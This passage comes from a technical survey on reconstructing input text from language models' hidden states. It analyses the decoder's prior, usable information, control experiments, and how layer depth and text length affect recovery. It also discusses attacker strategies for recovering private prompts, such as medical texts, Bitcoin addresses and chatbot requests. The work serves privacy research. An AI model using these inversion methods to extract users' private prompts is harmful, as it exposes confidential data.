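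A target model always computes the same hidden states for the same text, and Słowikowski and Majewski note that, under the injectivity theorem, each matrix of hidden states comes from exactly one text. The exact likelihood is therefore 1 for the true text and 0 for all others, so the prior makes no difference unless it is zero for the true text. A trained inverter can't check candidates as a search does, and it behaves as if several similar texts had about the same likelihood. Its choice among them then depends on the prior.

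Suppose the input text says "hosted by Carl Reiner", and the hidden state fits that phrase three times as well as "hosted by Billy Crystal", but the decoder's prior makes Crystal ten times as likely to host an awards ceremony. The combined odds are then ten to three for Crystal, so the inverter writes the wrong name even though the state favors the right one. If the text had named Crystal, the same inverter could have produced his name from the prior alone.

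### Two mistaken conclusions

If the decoder could have guessed a detail, its appearance in a reconstruction doesn't show that the hidden state held it. Li and colleagues found the same problem in models that answer questions about hidden states. A copy of Ministral trained to read hidden states answered 61% of their factual questions correctly, while an ordinary copy with only the source text and its own knowledge answered 68%. In further experiments, the trained readers' answers often reflected their own knowledge rather than the target model's.

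A detail missing from the reconstruction may still be in the hidden state if the inverter is too weak to recover it. Zhao and colleagues tested AVPO on clinical summaries before and after preference training, using hidden states from the same layer. With the supervised inverter, the answering model gave the patient's sex correctly in 96% of cases. With the inverter from after four rounds of preference training, it was correct in 70%, the same as when it had no text to read. Someone who tested only the later inverter might have concluded that the states contained nothing about sex.

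### Usable information

Ordinary information theory is little help here, because it also counts information that nobody can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are little use to anyone who can't decrypt them.

The paper proposes a measure called predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, can use. For an inverter, the family might be every network with a certain adapter and decoder, whatever its trained weights. The usable information is

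$$
I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to X) = \underbrace{\min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(x \mid \varnothing)\big]}_{\text{lowest loss without the state}} - \underbrace{\min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(x \mid h)\big]}_{\text{lowest loss with the state}}
$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty input, which *Data Checklist* (2024) defines as one with no information about the answer.

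A trained inverter is one member of its family and probably not the best, so its loss is at least as high as the second term. Using its loss in place of that term therefore gives a lower bound on the usable information, provided the first term, the no-state predictor's loss, is accurate. If researchers train the no-state predictor badly, its loss will be too high and the state will seem to contribute more than it does.

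Usable information also depends on how the information is encoded. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. *Data Checklist* explains that processing can make information more usable without adding any. Embed Parrot's network did this for the simple lookup that followed it. An inverter's results therefore give only a lower bound on the information in the hidden state, and a better inverter could raise that bound.

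The same subtraction works for a single text:

$$\log f(x \mid h) - \log f_0(x \mid \varnothing)$$

Here $f$ and $f_0$ are the best predictors with and without the state. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this value can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better without its input. Researchers could also calculate it for each token. In the awards passage, the hidden state would probably contribute little to predicting "hosted by" and a great deal to predicting "Reiner".

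Research on text compression already uses a measure of this kind. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trains a separate vector for each text until a language model can write the text from it. The paper then measures how much the model's cross-entropy on the text, in bits, is lower with the vector than without it. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) also uses this drop as its main measure of how much a vector holds.

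### Taking the state away

The strictest control retrains the inverter on shuffled pairs, in which each text is matched with an unrelated hidden state. Zhao and colleagues did this for Rep2Text, with Mistral-7B as the target, a three-billion-parameter Llama as the decoder and 16-token passages from Wikipedia. An inverter trained on shuffled pairs can learn what Wikipedia passages usually look like, but nothing about a particular passage. Another inverter received the correct states but had to write each passage's words in reverse order.

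| Measure | Correct states | Shuffled states | Correct states, reversed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.477 | 0.091 | 0.423 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.474 | 0.076 | 0.410 |
| BERTScore | 0.782 | 0.396 | 0.738 |
| Training loss | 1.329 | 3.078 | – |

Most of the token F1 depends on the hidden state. BERTScore falls by the same amount, 0.386, but starts much higher, so an inverter with no information specific to the passage still gets a BERTScore of 0.40.

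The losses also give a rough estimate of the usable information in the hidden state. Summed over 16 tokens, the loss is about 71 bits with shuffled states and 31 with correct ones, so the state contributes about 40 bits. Specifying 16 tokens from the decoder's vocabulary with no other information would take about 270 bits, so the decoder's knowledge of language removes about 200 bits of uncertainty, five times as much as the state does. These figures are approximate because they come from training losses, and training used label smoothing.

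The decoder can remove a lot of uncertainty about the text, but it scores only 0.09 without the state because it writes a plausible passage about the wrong subject. Once the state supplies the subject, the decoder can fill in much of the wording, and those words count toward the 0.48. So the control shows that the inverter needs the state, but subtracting 0.09 from 0.48 doesn't give how much of the score comes from the state.

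Token F1 fell by only 0.05 on the reversed passages, even though the decoder learned to predict text in its normal order and grammar is much less useful to it in reverse. Most of the recovered words therefore don't depend on the decoder guessing a fluent continuation. Associations between words on the same topic could still help it guess, since they work in either direction.

A control that takes less compute gives the same inverter the hidden state of a different passage. This is equivalent to scoring a reconstruction against the wrong source, which helps calibrate a similarity measure. But it underestimates how much of the text can be guessed without the state, because the inverter was never trained to guess without one.

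For AVPO, Zhao and colleagues measured a floor and a ceiling instead. The floor is the answering model's score with no text, and the ceiling is its score with the original text. A result can then be rescaled as

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The last column below applies this formula to their results after preference training.

| Question | Floor | AVPO | Ceiling | Rescaled |
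|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a harmful request | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Category of harm | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Patient's main complaint | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Patient's age, within two years | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Patient's sex | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The raw scores for sex and category look similar, but the rescaled ones are at opposite ends of the range. Sex has a rescaled score of zero even though several of the published reconstructions give it correctly, so wrong or missing answers in other reconstructions must have offset the correct ones.

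This floor accounts for guesses by the answering model, but not for guesses by the inverter's decoder. Neither the AVPO paper nor *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, which introduced Embed Parrot, reports an inverter trained without hidden states.

### Texts the decoder can't guess

Researchers can also keep the hidden state and choose texts that the decoder's prior does little to predict. The decoder may have memorised passages from Wikipedia, so one option is to use texts written after it was trained. It can't have memorised those word for word, though it can still guess from general knowledge.

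A decoder has almost no chance of guessing a random string. The Bitcoin addresses that Dai and colleagues used are nearly random, so recovering even 22% of them is strong evidence that the activations identified their characters. A failure on random strings is harder to interpret, because most inverters were trained on few of them.

A researcher can test a single detail by changing it in the source text, running the target model again and inverting the new state. Suppose the researcher replaces the host in the awards passage with an unknown person. If the new name appears in the reconstruction, it came from the state. If Carl Reiner's name still appears, the decoder supplied it.

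Another option is to sample many reconstructions of one state and see which details stay the same. A product name that changes between samples is probably the decoder's guess. But a strong prior can also keep a detail the same, as it might with the stock sentence about cone snails, so the samples need to be compared with those from an inverter trained on shuffled states.

When the target's weights are available, a search provides a further check, because Dong and colleagues' searches assume nothing about the kind of text the victim wrote. If a search recovers a name that the trained inverter missed, the name was in the hidden states.

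### A classifier that may have ignored its input

The 2025 reproduction study by Tragoudaras and colleagues appears to contain an accidental no-state control. One baseline, a classifier that predicts which vocabulary words occur in the embedded sentence, had the same F1 on casual chat, 21.38, for three different embedding models. About 78% of its predictions were right, but it found only 12% of the words and almost none of the names. These figures imply roughly two predictions per sentence.

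A classifier that ignored the embedding and always predicted the same few common tokens, such as "i" and the full stop, would produce this pattern. The original study reported an F1 of 29 to 30 for the same three models. Tragoudaras and colleagues suggest that randomness or differences in set-up explain such discrepancies. They reused the original study's decision thresholds instead of tuning their own, which may be why so few words passed.

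If this explanation is right, an attack can reach an F1 of 21 on this chat data without any information about the sentence, and a better constant guess might score higher. The generative attack scored 53 to 63 with the same embedding models. Its lead was much smaller on Wikipedia sentences, where it scored 32 to 36 and the classifier scored about 19.

The study also includes a deliberate comparison with and without embeddings. Its purpose was to find out whether embedding models leak their training data. A language model masked the names in Wikipedia sentences on which the embedding models had trained, and also suggested substitutes, such as von Kluge for Rommel. The attacker then received the embedding of the masked sentence and assigned a likelihood to the original names and to the substitutes. For one embedding model, the average log-likelihoods per masked token were:

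| | With embedding | Without embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | −10.40 | −11.05 |
| Substitute names | −13.33 | −11.26 |

Without the embedding, the attacker rated the original names and the substitutes almost equally likely. Adding the embedding made the original names more likely and the substitutes much less likely. Tragoudaras and colleagues describe gaps of this size as a difference of about 30% in probability, but their percentages are ratios of log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood gap of 2.93 makes an original token about 19 times as likely as a substitute.

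They conclude that the embeddings leak training data. But they didn't compare these sentences with any that the embedding models had never seen, so the preference could also come from general associations between the remaining words and the missing names. The attacker was also never trained without an embedding, which makes its no-embedding scores less reliable. Over whole sentences, the embedding lowered the log-likelihood of the original from −4.83 to −5.15 per token. This is a negative contribution of the kind described earlier, and it may have occurred because the attacker was trained on casual chat and not on Wikipedia.

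### The blank lines in WikiText

Embed Parrot, trained only on financial text, reached a ROUGE-1 of 98.6 on WikiText items of fewer than eight tokens, with Llama2-7B as the target. Items of 8 to 15 tokens scored 47.7, and no group of longer items scored above 51. *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* speculates that Llama2 had memorised WikiText during pre-training. But memorisation should help with longer items too, so it wouldn't explain the abrupt drop at eight tokens. Shortness alone doesn't explain the high score either, because equally short financial items scored only 67.

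Blank lines are a better explanation. WikiText stores articles line by line, and many of the lines are empty. In *Lots of empty strings*, charles-godfrey posted five random rows from a larger version of the collection, and at least two were blank. The Embed Parrot paper gives 44.8 thousand lines, which matches the 44,836 rows listed for the smaller version on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, so apparently nobody removed the blank ones.

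Llama2's tokenizer normally puts a start marker before every text, so a blank line becomes a text of one token. Nothing comes before the marker, so its hidden state is always the same, and every text used to train Embed Parrot would have begun with that state. If the scoring treated the marker as a word, every blank line would get a perfect score. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and F1 are in fact all 98.58 for this group, whereas F1 differs from ROUGE-1 in every other WikiText group.

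The overall scores also fit this explanation. Llama2's ROUGE-1 for all of WikiText was 66, as expected if about a third of the lines scored 98.6 and the rest about 49. For ChatGLM-6B, the overall F1 of 67.24 is higher than the F1 of any length group. An average can't exceed all its parts, so some lines must be missing from the groups. The overall ROUGE-1 is only 40.08. Blank lines could explain both the high F1 and the low ROUGE-1 if ChatGLM's version of them contained no countable words, because some F1 scripts treat two empty texts as a perfect match, while ROUGE usually gives them 0. If a third of the lines scored this way, the others would average 51 on F1 and 60 on ROUGE-1, both within the range of the published groups.

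Headings are a less likely cause. WikiText marks them with equals signs, which are easy to guess, but the words in them vary, and an average of 98.6 would be unlikely if many headings contained mistakes.

A new test without blank lines would show whether they caused the 98.6. If they did, the score is not evidence of memorisation, and an inverter without access to the hidden state could match it by always writing nothing. Embed Parrot's ROUGE-1 for Llama2 on WikiText would also be about 49 instead of 66, so its performance outside finance would be much worse than the paper concludes.

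## How layer depth changes reconstruction

An inverter normally works on hidden states from one layer. Text should become harder to reconstruct at deeper layers when the inverter receives a hidden state for every token, but at first easier when it receives only the last token's state.

### What the layers add

Take the input embeddings as layer 0. Each position then holds only its own token's embedding, so a lookup recovers the whole text. Later layers add to this vector without deleting anything, but the additions can become much larger than the embedding. If $w$ is the embedding, $\Delta$ is the sum of the additions, and the two are at right angles, then

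$$\cos(h_\ell, w) = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2}}$$

Once the additions are ten times as long as the embedding, the cosine is down to 0.1. Lookup could still work at that point if the additions were random. Llama-2 7B has 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the closest of 32,000 random vectors of that size would typically have a cosine of only about 0.06. But late layers push the hidden state towards a prediction of the next token, which can make some other token's embedding the closest match.

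The last token's state starts out with almost no information about the text. At layer 0, the state at "Bob" is the same in "Alice likes Bob" and "Carol hates Bob". Attention in the first layer then adds a weighted sum over all the positions. Leaving out normalisation, one attention head adds

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\, M w_{t_j}$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. One layer is therefore enough to make the last state depend on every word, but the words arrive blended together, and many may have tiny weights. In later layers, "Bob" can draw on a state at "likes" that already contains something about Alice. Recovery should improve as this continues, and it may get worse near the end, where the state has to be ready for predicting the next token.

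In the per-token setting, these expectations concern how easy the states are to read, not how much information they contain. The full set of states at one layer determines the set at the next, so later layers can't add information about the text, and under the injectivity theorem they don't remove any. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on the states of one layer at a time, it recovered every token, including those in the roughly one-tenth of prompts that were random strings of tokens.

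### Per-token results

The most complete set of results for the per-token setting comes from an untrained method. *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* gives the token F1 of nearest-embedding lookup at regular intervals through two models:

| Layer | Llama2-7B | ChatGLM-6B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.07 | 99.94 |
| 5 | 73.44 | 96.46 |
| 10 | 65.39 | 93.94 |
| 15 | 61.73 | 91.23 |
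| 20 | 53.50 | 60.68 |
| 25 | 39.30 | 51.78 |
| 30 | 26.08 | – |
| Last | 16.67 | 40.23 |

The paper's layer 0 is probably the output of the first layer, at least for Llama, because lookup on the input embeddings would be almost perfect. Both models' scores fall with depth, as expected, but Llama's declines steadily, while ChatGLM's stays above 90 until layer 15 and then drops by 30 points.

The paper's other untrained method, which uses the model's own output layer, behaves very differently on Llama. Its F1 rises from 0.17 at layer 0 to 23.01 at the last layer, where it overtakes lookup. The paper attributes the contrast with ChatGLM to the models' different architectures. A simpler explanation for the rise is that the output layer is trained to predict the next token, and a correct prediction is also a word in the text, one position later. Token F1 ignores position, so it counts these predictions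 as recovered words. If so, the rising score measures how well Llama predicts the text rather than how well its states preserve their own tokens.

Lookup also exaggerates the effect of depth. At layer 30 of Llama2-7B, lookup scored 26, while Embed Parrot scored about 62. The researchers expected Embed Parrot to do even better on earlier layers but didn't test this. Other trained per-token inverters were also tested on a limited range of layers. Dong and colleagues tested their T5 inverter only on middle layers, and Li and colleagues used layer 15 because earlier work on reading activations had used it. The high scores from these inverters therefore don't show how accuracy changes with depth.

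Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifier is an exception. With enough suitable training data, it stayed accurate at every layer they tried. With only one example per token, matching states to examples worked far worse at deep layers than at early ones. A shortage of training data can therefore cause much of the apparent effect of depth.

The same problem affects a newer test. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) trained a small three-layer network to identify the token behind each hidden state of Mistral 7B. Layer numbers again start at 0, so layer 1 is the output of the second layer.

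| Layer | Correct on first guess | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 56.6% |
| 7 | 34.8% | 46.2% |

The decline is large, but the experiment was very small. Cunningham used about 880 training examples for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and tested on 221, and results varied by about 10% between runs. At layer 1, four extra guesses raised accuracy by only three points, which suggests that most errors there involved tokens missing from the training data, which the network could not have learned. At layer 7, the extra guesses raised accuracy by 11 points, so the correct token was more often among those next four guesses. Deeper states do seem harder for the network to read, but an attacker with more data might see a much smaller decline.

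*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen hidden states of each layer. Each probe applies a learned linear map to a hidden state and compares the result with the model's input embeddings, which amounts to lookup with a learned correction. The probes identify tokens very well in the earliest layers, less well in the middle, somewhat better in later layers, and worse again near the end. Some of the information that is hard to read in the middle layers is evidently still present, because it couldn't otherwise become readable again later. It may have stayed at the same position in a less accessible form, or attention may have brought it back from another position.

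Depth also affects some features of a word more than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that a word's identity was harder to extract with probes from later layers, while its inflection, such as tense or number, stayed readable throughout. A late-layer inverter might therefore keep a verb's tense but choose the wrong verb. Embed Parrot made the opposite error when it replaced "People" with "Person", keeping the word but changing its number. This may be due more to its cosine objective than to the hidden state.

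### Searches at different depths

Search-based inversion is a useful comparison because it uses no training data. Dong and colleagues applied a search designed for deep layers to four of Llama-2 7B's 32 layers, using 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Layer | Exact match | Token F1 | Average F1 of the other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 | 66 |
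| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 | 55 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 | 66 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 | 54 |

Exact match falls with each step to a deeper layer, but token F1 is six points higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. The F1 gap is unlikely to be due to sampling, whereas the four-point difference in exact match between these layers could be. The search recovered whole prompts about equally often at both layers, but its failures at layer 16 were worse, with many stray tokens from other languages.

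Dong and colleagues suspect that the search process is the cause. At layer 16 the search stopped improving after 20,000 steps, while at layer 24 it continued to improve until step 30,000. Lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, didn't help. But with a still lower learning rate and a different measure of distance, the same kind of search reached a token F1 of about 97 on long medical prompts at the middle layer of Llama-3 8B. The model and prompts were different, but this result makes it unlikely that middle layers are inherently hard to invert.

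The probe results show a similar dip in the middle layers and recovery in later ones, so the middle states may really encode the text less directly. But a search doesn't require a state to be linearly readable, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

Depth affects a search mainly through its gradient, which gives the direction of each step. To find the gradient for an input embedding $e$, the search has to work backwards through every layer:

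$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e} = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_\ell^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance between the candidate's hidden states and the observed ones, and each $J$ describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. If every layer multiplied the gradient by ten, eight layers would multiply it by 100 million. In a simpler search by Dong and colleagues, which adjusts the embeddings directly, gradients at layer 8 reached about 10<sup>12</sup>. Token F1 was 88 at both layer 2 and layer 8, but exact match fell from 53% to 6%. At layer 16, the simpler search's F1 was below 8, while the deep-layer search, which kept its gradients small, scored 69. Most of the simpler search's collapse was therefore not caused by missing information.

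Fan and colleagues also found that inversion doesn't get steadily harder with depth. They measured how much a small error in the observed activations grows when a search converts those activations back into an input. Some layers amplified errors strongly and were hard to invert. Errors grew little in the easier layers, which included many activation layers that apply a simple nonlinear function to each number.

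### Single-vector results

The main results in the single-vector setting come from two sets of experiments led by Zhao. For Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, from layer 5 to layer 30, and tested the adapters on 16-token Wikipedia passages.

Recovery improved with depth at first. ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the structure score were highest at layer 10, while ROUGE-1 and the entity score were highest at layer 15. The topic score stayed roughly level from layers 10 to 20. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model encodes grammar best around layer 10 and individual words and names around layer 15, then compresses these details into a more general representation of the topic.

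The broad pattern, in which recovery of the wording rises early and falls later, is more convincing than the exact order of the peaks. ROUGE-L measures matching words in the right order, not grammar. At layer 10 it averaged 0.47, against 0.48 for ROUGE-1, so word order hardly affected the score. With 1,000 test passages and the spread of scores that Zhao and colleagues report, a difference of less than about 0.02 between neighbouring layers could also be chance.

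The AVPO experiments gave a different result for late layers. Zhao and colleagues trained inverters on six layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from layer 3 to the final layer, 31, and six layers of Mistral-Small-24B, from layer 4 to the final layer, 39. Early layers were again the hardest to invert, but gist and detail scores generally kept improving with depth. For Llama, the final layer gave the best inverter with every decoder in the main comparison. For Mistral, the best layer was 34 or 39, depending on the decoder.

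The effect of depth varied with the kind of text. Reconstructions of news and scientific prose improved most with depth, especially in detail scores. Tweets and other emotional texts were easy to recover by the middle layers, and their reconstructions improved little afterwards, perhaps because the general mood of a text is available early. Reconstructions of requests to chatbots depended less on the deepest layers. Wikipedia passages had low gist scores at every layer, and their detail scores improved only slightly in late layers.

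After preference training, Wikipedia detail scores dropped at the final layer, mostly because some outputs were repetitive. In the remaining outputs, the inverter recovered about the same share of names and numbers as before but added more wrong ones.

### Why the late layers disagree

Rep2Text lost wording after layer 15, while AVPO usually did best near the end. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

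| | Rep2Text | AVPO |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Llama-3.1-8B, not instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral |
| Deepest layer | 30 | Final layer |
| Texts | Wikipedia, cut at random points | Six kinds of text |
| Length | Exactly 16 tokens | Up to 64 tokens |
| Decoder | Frozen | Trained with LoRA |
| Scores | Word overlap and judged similarity | Answers to questions |

Only some of these differences have been tested across layers. The kind of text is the best-supported explanation, since AVPO's results show that Wikipedia gains unusually little from late layers. It can't be the whole explanation, because AVPO's Wikipedia scores mostly levelled off, whereas Rep2Text's word overlap fell. Where a passage ends may also matter, since AVPO's Wikipedia texts consist of complete sentences, while Rep2Text's usually break off mid-sentence. The last state may mostly hold information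 about the next word when a phrase is unfinished, and more about the general subject after a full stop.

In AVPO, scores rose with layer depth even before preference training, so preference training can't be the cause of the rise. The match between decoder and target is also unlikely to be the cause, since a Qwen3-4B decoder showed the same pattern as a copy of the target model.

Training the decoder could still help it adapt to late states. Rep2Text's adapter gives its frozen decoder a copy of the hidden state plus a learned correction. The decoder normally takes input embeddings, which early states resemble more closely than late ones, so late states may need a larger correction. Neither set of experiments compared frozen and trained decoders across layers.

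The choice of score probably explains part of the disagreement. Rep2Text's topic score stayed high into deeper layers than its word overlap did, and a reconstruction can contain the correct answer to a question without using the original wording. But AVPO's detail questions often require exact facts, and scores on these questions also rose with depth for news and scientific texts. Zhao and colleagues report only gist and detail scores for each layer, so measuring word overlap in the same reconstructions would test this explanation with little extra work.

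Text length and instruction tuning remain untested as explanations. A longer text may need more layers of attention before its content reaches the last token, which would move the peak to a later layer. But Rep2Text varied length only at layer 10, and AVPO didn't compare lengths at different layers. Both of AVPO's target models are instruction-tuned, so it has no comparison with base models.

The best layer to read from can depend on the reading method. When Zhao and colleagues trained Activation Oracles and LatentQA on the same questions and the same Mistral states, Activation Oracles did best at layer 19 and LatentQA at layer 39. One difference is that Activation Oracles add a rescaled version of the state to the decoder's own activations, while LatentQA inserts the original vector in place of a token. The layer where a method does best is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores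 the most information.

Direct evidence also shows that a final state can preserve wording. Dong and colleagues compared their searches with logit2text, an earlier trained inverter that reads only the model's scores for each possible next token. On the same 479 prompts to Llama-2, logit2text reached a token F1 of 75 and recovered 25% of prompts exactly. The model computes these scores from the last token's final hidden state alone, so an inverter with access to that state could do at least as well. The prompts are more predictable than Wikipedia passages, which makes the decoder's guesses more useful. Even so, Rep2Text's decline in late layers is probably due partly to its inverter, not only to a loss of detail in the model.

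## How text length changes reconstruction

Longer texts are a bigger problem in the single-vector setting than in the per-token setting, where each extra token adds another hidden state.

### How much text one vector can hold

The gap between the 270 bits of a 16-token passage and the 65,536 bits of a hidden state is one case of a general limit. If a vector has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each, the number of arbitrary tokens $L$ that it can store satisfies

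$$L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is about 3,860 tokens. Ordinary English could exceed this, because a good decoder can predict much of it unaided.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* tested how much of this capacity a model can use by optimising a separate vector for each text. With one such vector placed before its input, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from books with at least 99% accuracy. It reproduced as many tokens of fan fiction published after its release, so memorised books don't explain the result. With random words, the limit was 792 tokens. In all three cases, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty by 4,500 to 4,900 bits. A text fits if the model's total uncertainty about it is below that amount, regardless of its token count.

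The 99% figure overstates how well the model reconstructs text unaided, because the model always received the correct preceding tokens. *Progressive Cramming* found that the remaining errors fall mostly on the first two tokens, which throws off the rest of the text when the model generates it unaided. Its method adds one token at a time and continues only if the model reproduces the whole text so far without error. Llama-3.1-8B still averaged 1,438 tokens per vector, all generated correctly and unaided. A version cut down to its first four layers and briefly retrained reached 400, so the limit depends on the decoder as well as the vector.

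*Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* (2026) optimises vectors that, when added at an inner layer, make a frozen model regenerate stored sentences.

But these vectors, unlike ordinary hidden states, come from a long search for each text. *GradMem* (2026) stored 32 tokens in one vector at 99% accuracy with only two optimisation steps per text, using Llama-3.2-3B and adapters trained for the purpose. Encoders that compress a text without a search rarely store more than ten tokens per vector without loss, according to *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. *CoRoVA* (2025), a paper on code completion, describes an attempt to train a network to produce crammed vectors directly, but the network could only memorise a small set of them. The same text could lead to vectors that were far apart, and a slight change to a vector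 often produced a completely different text.

A last-token state comes from one pass through a model that wasn't trained to store text, so ten tokens is a fairer comparison than 1,438. By that standard, recovering half of a 16-token passage is a respectable result.

### From 8 tokens to 64

For Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues trained separate adapters for passages of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, using layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.6 at 8 tokens to 0.48 at 16 and about 0.3 at 64. The inverter still recovered more tokens from longer passages: about 5 out of 8, 8 out of 16 and 19 out of 64. Part of that increase is due to chance, because any two long English passages share words such as "the" and "of".

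The structure score also fell steeply. The entity, topic and BERTScore results fell much less, with 64-token passages scoring within 20% of 8-token ones. This is likely because a longer passage usually still has one topic. Each added sentence gives the model more evidence of that topic, but also adds details that the last state may not keep.

One 64-token passage is about the Advocate General for Northern Ireland, an office created in 2010. The reconstruction describes a Scottish office created in 1999. It scores 0.41 on ROUGE-1 but 0.08 on ROUGE-2, so it shares many words with the source but few two-word phrases. The judge still gave it 0.8 for topic. The reconstruction of another passage, about a German submarine, names the right engines but starts about a sentence too early and stops before the end. It gets full marks for topic and entities, and 0.4 for structure.

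The inverter can get a high topic score even when it gets the subject wrong. It turned a 32-token passage about William Robertson Nicoll, of the Scottish Free Church, into one about a minister called John Duncan, with different dates of birth and death. The reconstruction also scored 0.8 for topic.

Some long passages can be reconstructed almost intact. The reconstruction of a description of the film *Rush Hour 2* scored 0.84 on ROUGE-1 and named the correct director, writer and star. It also gave the year of the first film, which the source doesn't mention, so the decoder probably relied partly on facts memorized in training.

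Rep2Text's design may exaggerate the effect of length. The larger of the two matrices in its adapter has about 537 million weights at 64 tokens, four times as many as at 16, but both versions were trained on the same number of passages. The query-based adapter in AVPO doesn't grow this way, but Zhao and colleagues also limited its texts to 64 tokens.

### One hidden state for every token

Embed Parrot shows little sign of a length limit in the per-token setting. The table gives its token F1 scores from *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*. The financial texts come from the collection used for training, and the WikiText column leaves out the shortest items because blank lines probably distort their scores.

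| Length in tokens | Llama2-7B, financial | ChatGLM-6B, financial | Llama2-7B, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | 66.5 | 49.3 | – |
| 8–15 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 47.1 |
| 16–31 | 61.8 | 69.0 | 47.4 |
| 32–63 | 60.2 | 70.4 | 46.3 |
| 64–127 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 43.2 |
| 128–255 | 59.3 | 70.4 | 43.9 |
| 256–511 | 51.4 | 61.8 | 43.4 |
| 512–1,023 | – | – | 43.5 |

On financial texts, Llama2-7B's F1 falls by seven points up to 255 tokens, then by eight more in the next length group. Length alone is unlikely to explain the later drop, because the WikiText scores stay level well beyond that length. The financial texts were short on average, so Embed Parrot probably had few long examples to learn from, and the few long test items may have been unusual.

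ChatGLM-6B has the opposite problem, with its lowest financial score on the shortest texts. The paper suggests that the model's architecture captures relationships between tokens better, so the hidden states of longer texts contain more information. A simpler possibility is that Embed Parrot makes one or two errors in nearly every text, perhaps at the beginning or end. Two errors would greatly lower the score of a four-word text but hardly affect that of a hundred-word one.

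Search-based inversion provides stronger evidence that long texts remain recoverable. Dong and colleagues used hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3 8B to recover a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token F1 of 86.9. Roughly 500 tokens were still wrong, and every reconstruction of the long prompts they tested on this model contained at least one error.

Their search works on all positions at once. Słowikowski and Majewski's search recovers one token at a time, which makes it more sensitive to length. Later tokens were harder to find than earlier ones, and one wrong token spoiled the match at every later position. At its most accurate, this search recovered 97.5% of ten-token texts exactly. If the error rate per token stayed the same, it would recover only about 8% of thousand-token texts, and the growing difficulty would lower that further. But the mismatch with the observed hidden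 states jumps at the first wrong token, so an attacker could go back to that point and try another candidate.

### Omissions in long outputs

Generative inverters have more trouble with length, even when they receive every hidden state. To find the best training length for their T5 inverter, Dong and colleagues capped the NoRobots training texts at 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. They then tested each version on the 100 longest prompts from a collection of counselling messages and another of coding problems. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, a cap of 256 worked best. They also ran inverters trained on Llama-3.1 against the closely related Llama-3, and those scores show how much the cap matters. On counselling messages, token F1 was 54 with a cap of 128, 79 with 256 and 63 with 512. (For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the best cap was 512.)

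Surprisingly, longer training texts made the inverter worse on long prompts, possibly because it was trained too little. These versions were trained for up to three passes over NoRobots, a small collection, and the inverter only began to produce usable prompts in the third. Dong and colleagues extended training to ten passes only for the 256-token version, so the versions with longer caps might have caught up with longer training.

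The cap may also be one reason T5 leaves sentences out of long prompts. An inverter trained only on outputs of at most 256 tokens may have learned to stop early. This would explain omissions at the end of a prompt, but not in the middle.

An output can omit much of the prompt and still get a fairly high token F1. On prompts of about a thousand tokens, the inverter's token F1 was 81.6. If every word of the output were correct, that score would mean that about 31% of the prompt was missing.

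An attacker might avoid the problem by splitting the hidden states into overlapping blocks of about 200 and inverting each block separately. The inverter would need training on blocks from the middle of texts, because those hidden states also reflect words before the block. The classifier of Luo, Yu and Xiao takes this approach to the extreme by using single-token blocks, so it can't skip a sentence.

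Researchers have tested few other generative inverters on long texts. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) reconstructs text from a different kind of record, a list of the specialised parts of a model that processed each token. Its best results are for texts of 32 tokens, and it leaves the limits of reconstruction at hundreds or thousands of tokens to future work.

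### Do decoders lose touch with the hidden states?

Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, give a general explanation for why trained decoders perform poorly on long prompts. In the designs they discuss, the decoder receives the activations only at the start of generation. They argue that as the output grows, it depends less on the activations, and errors accumulate.

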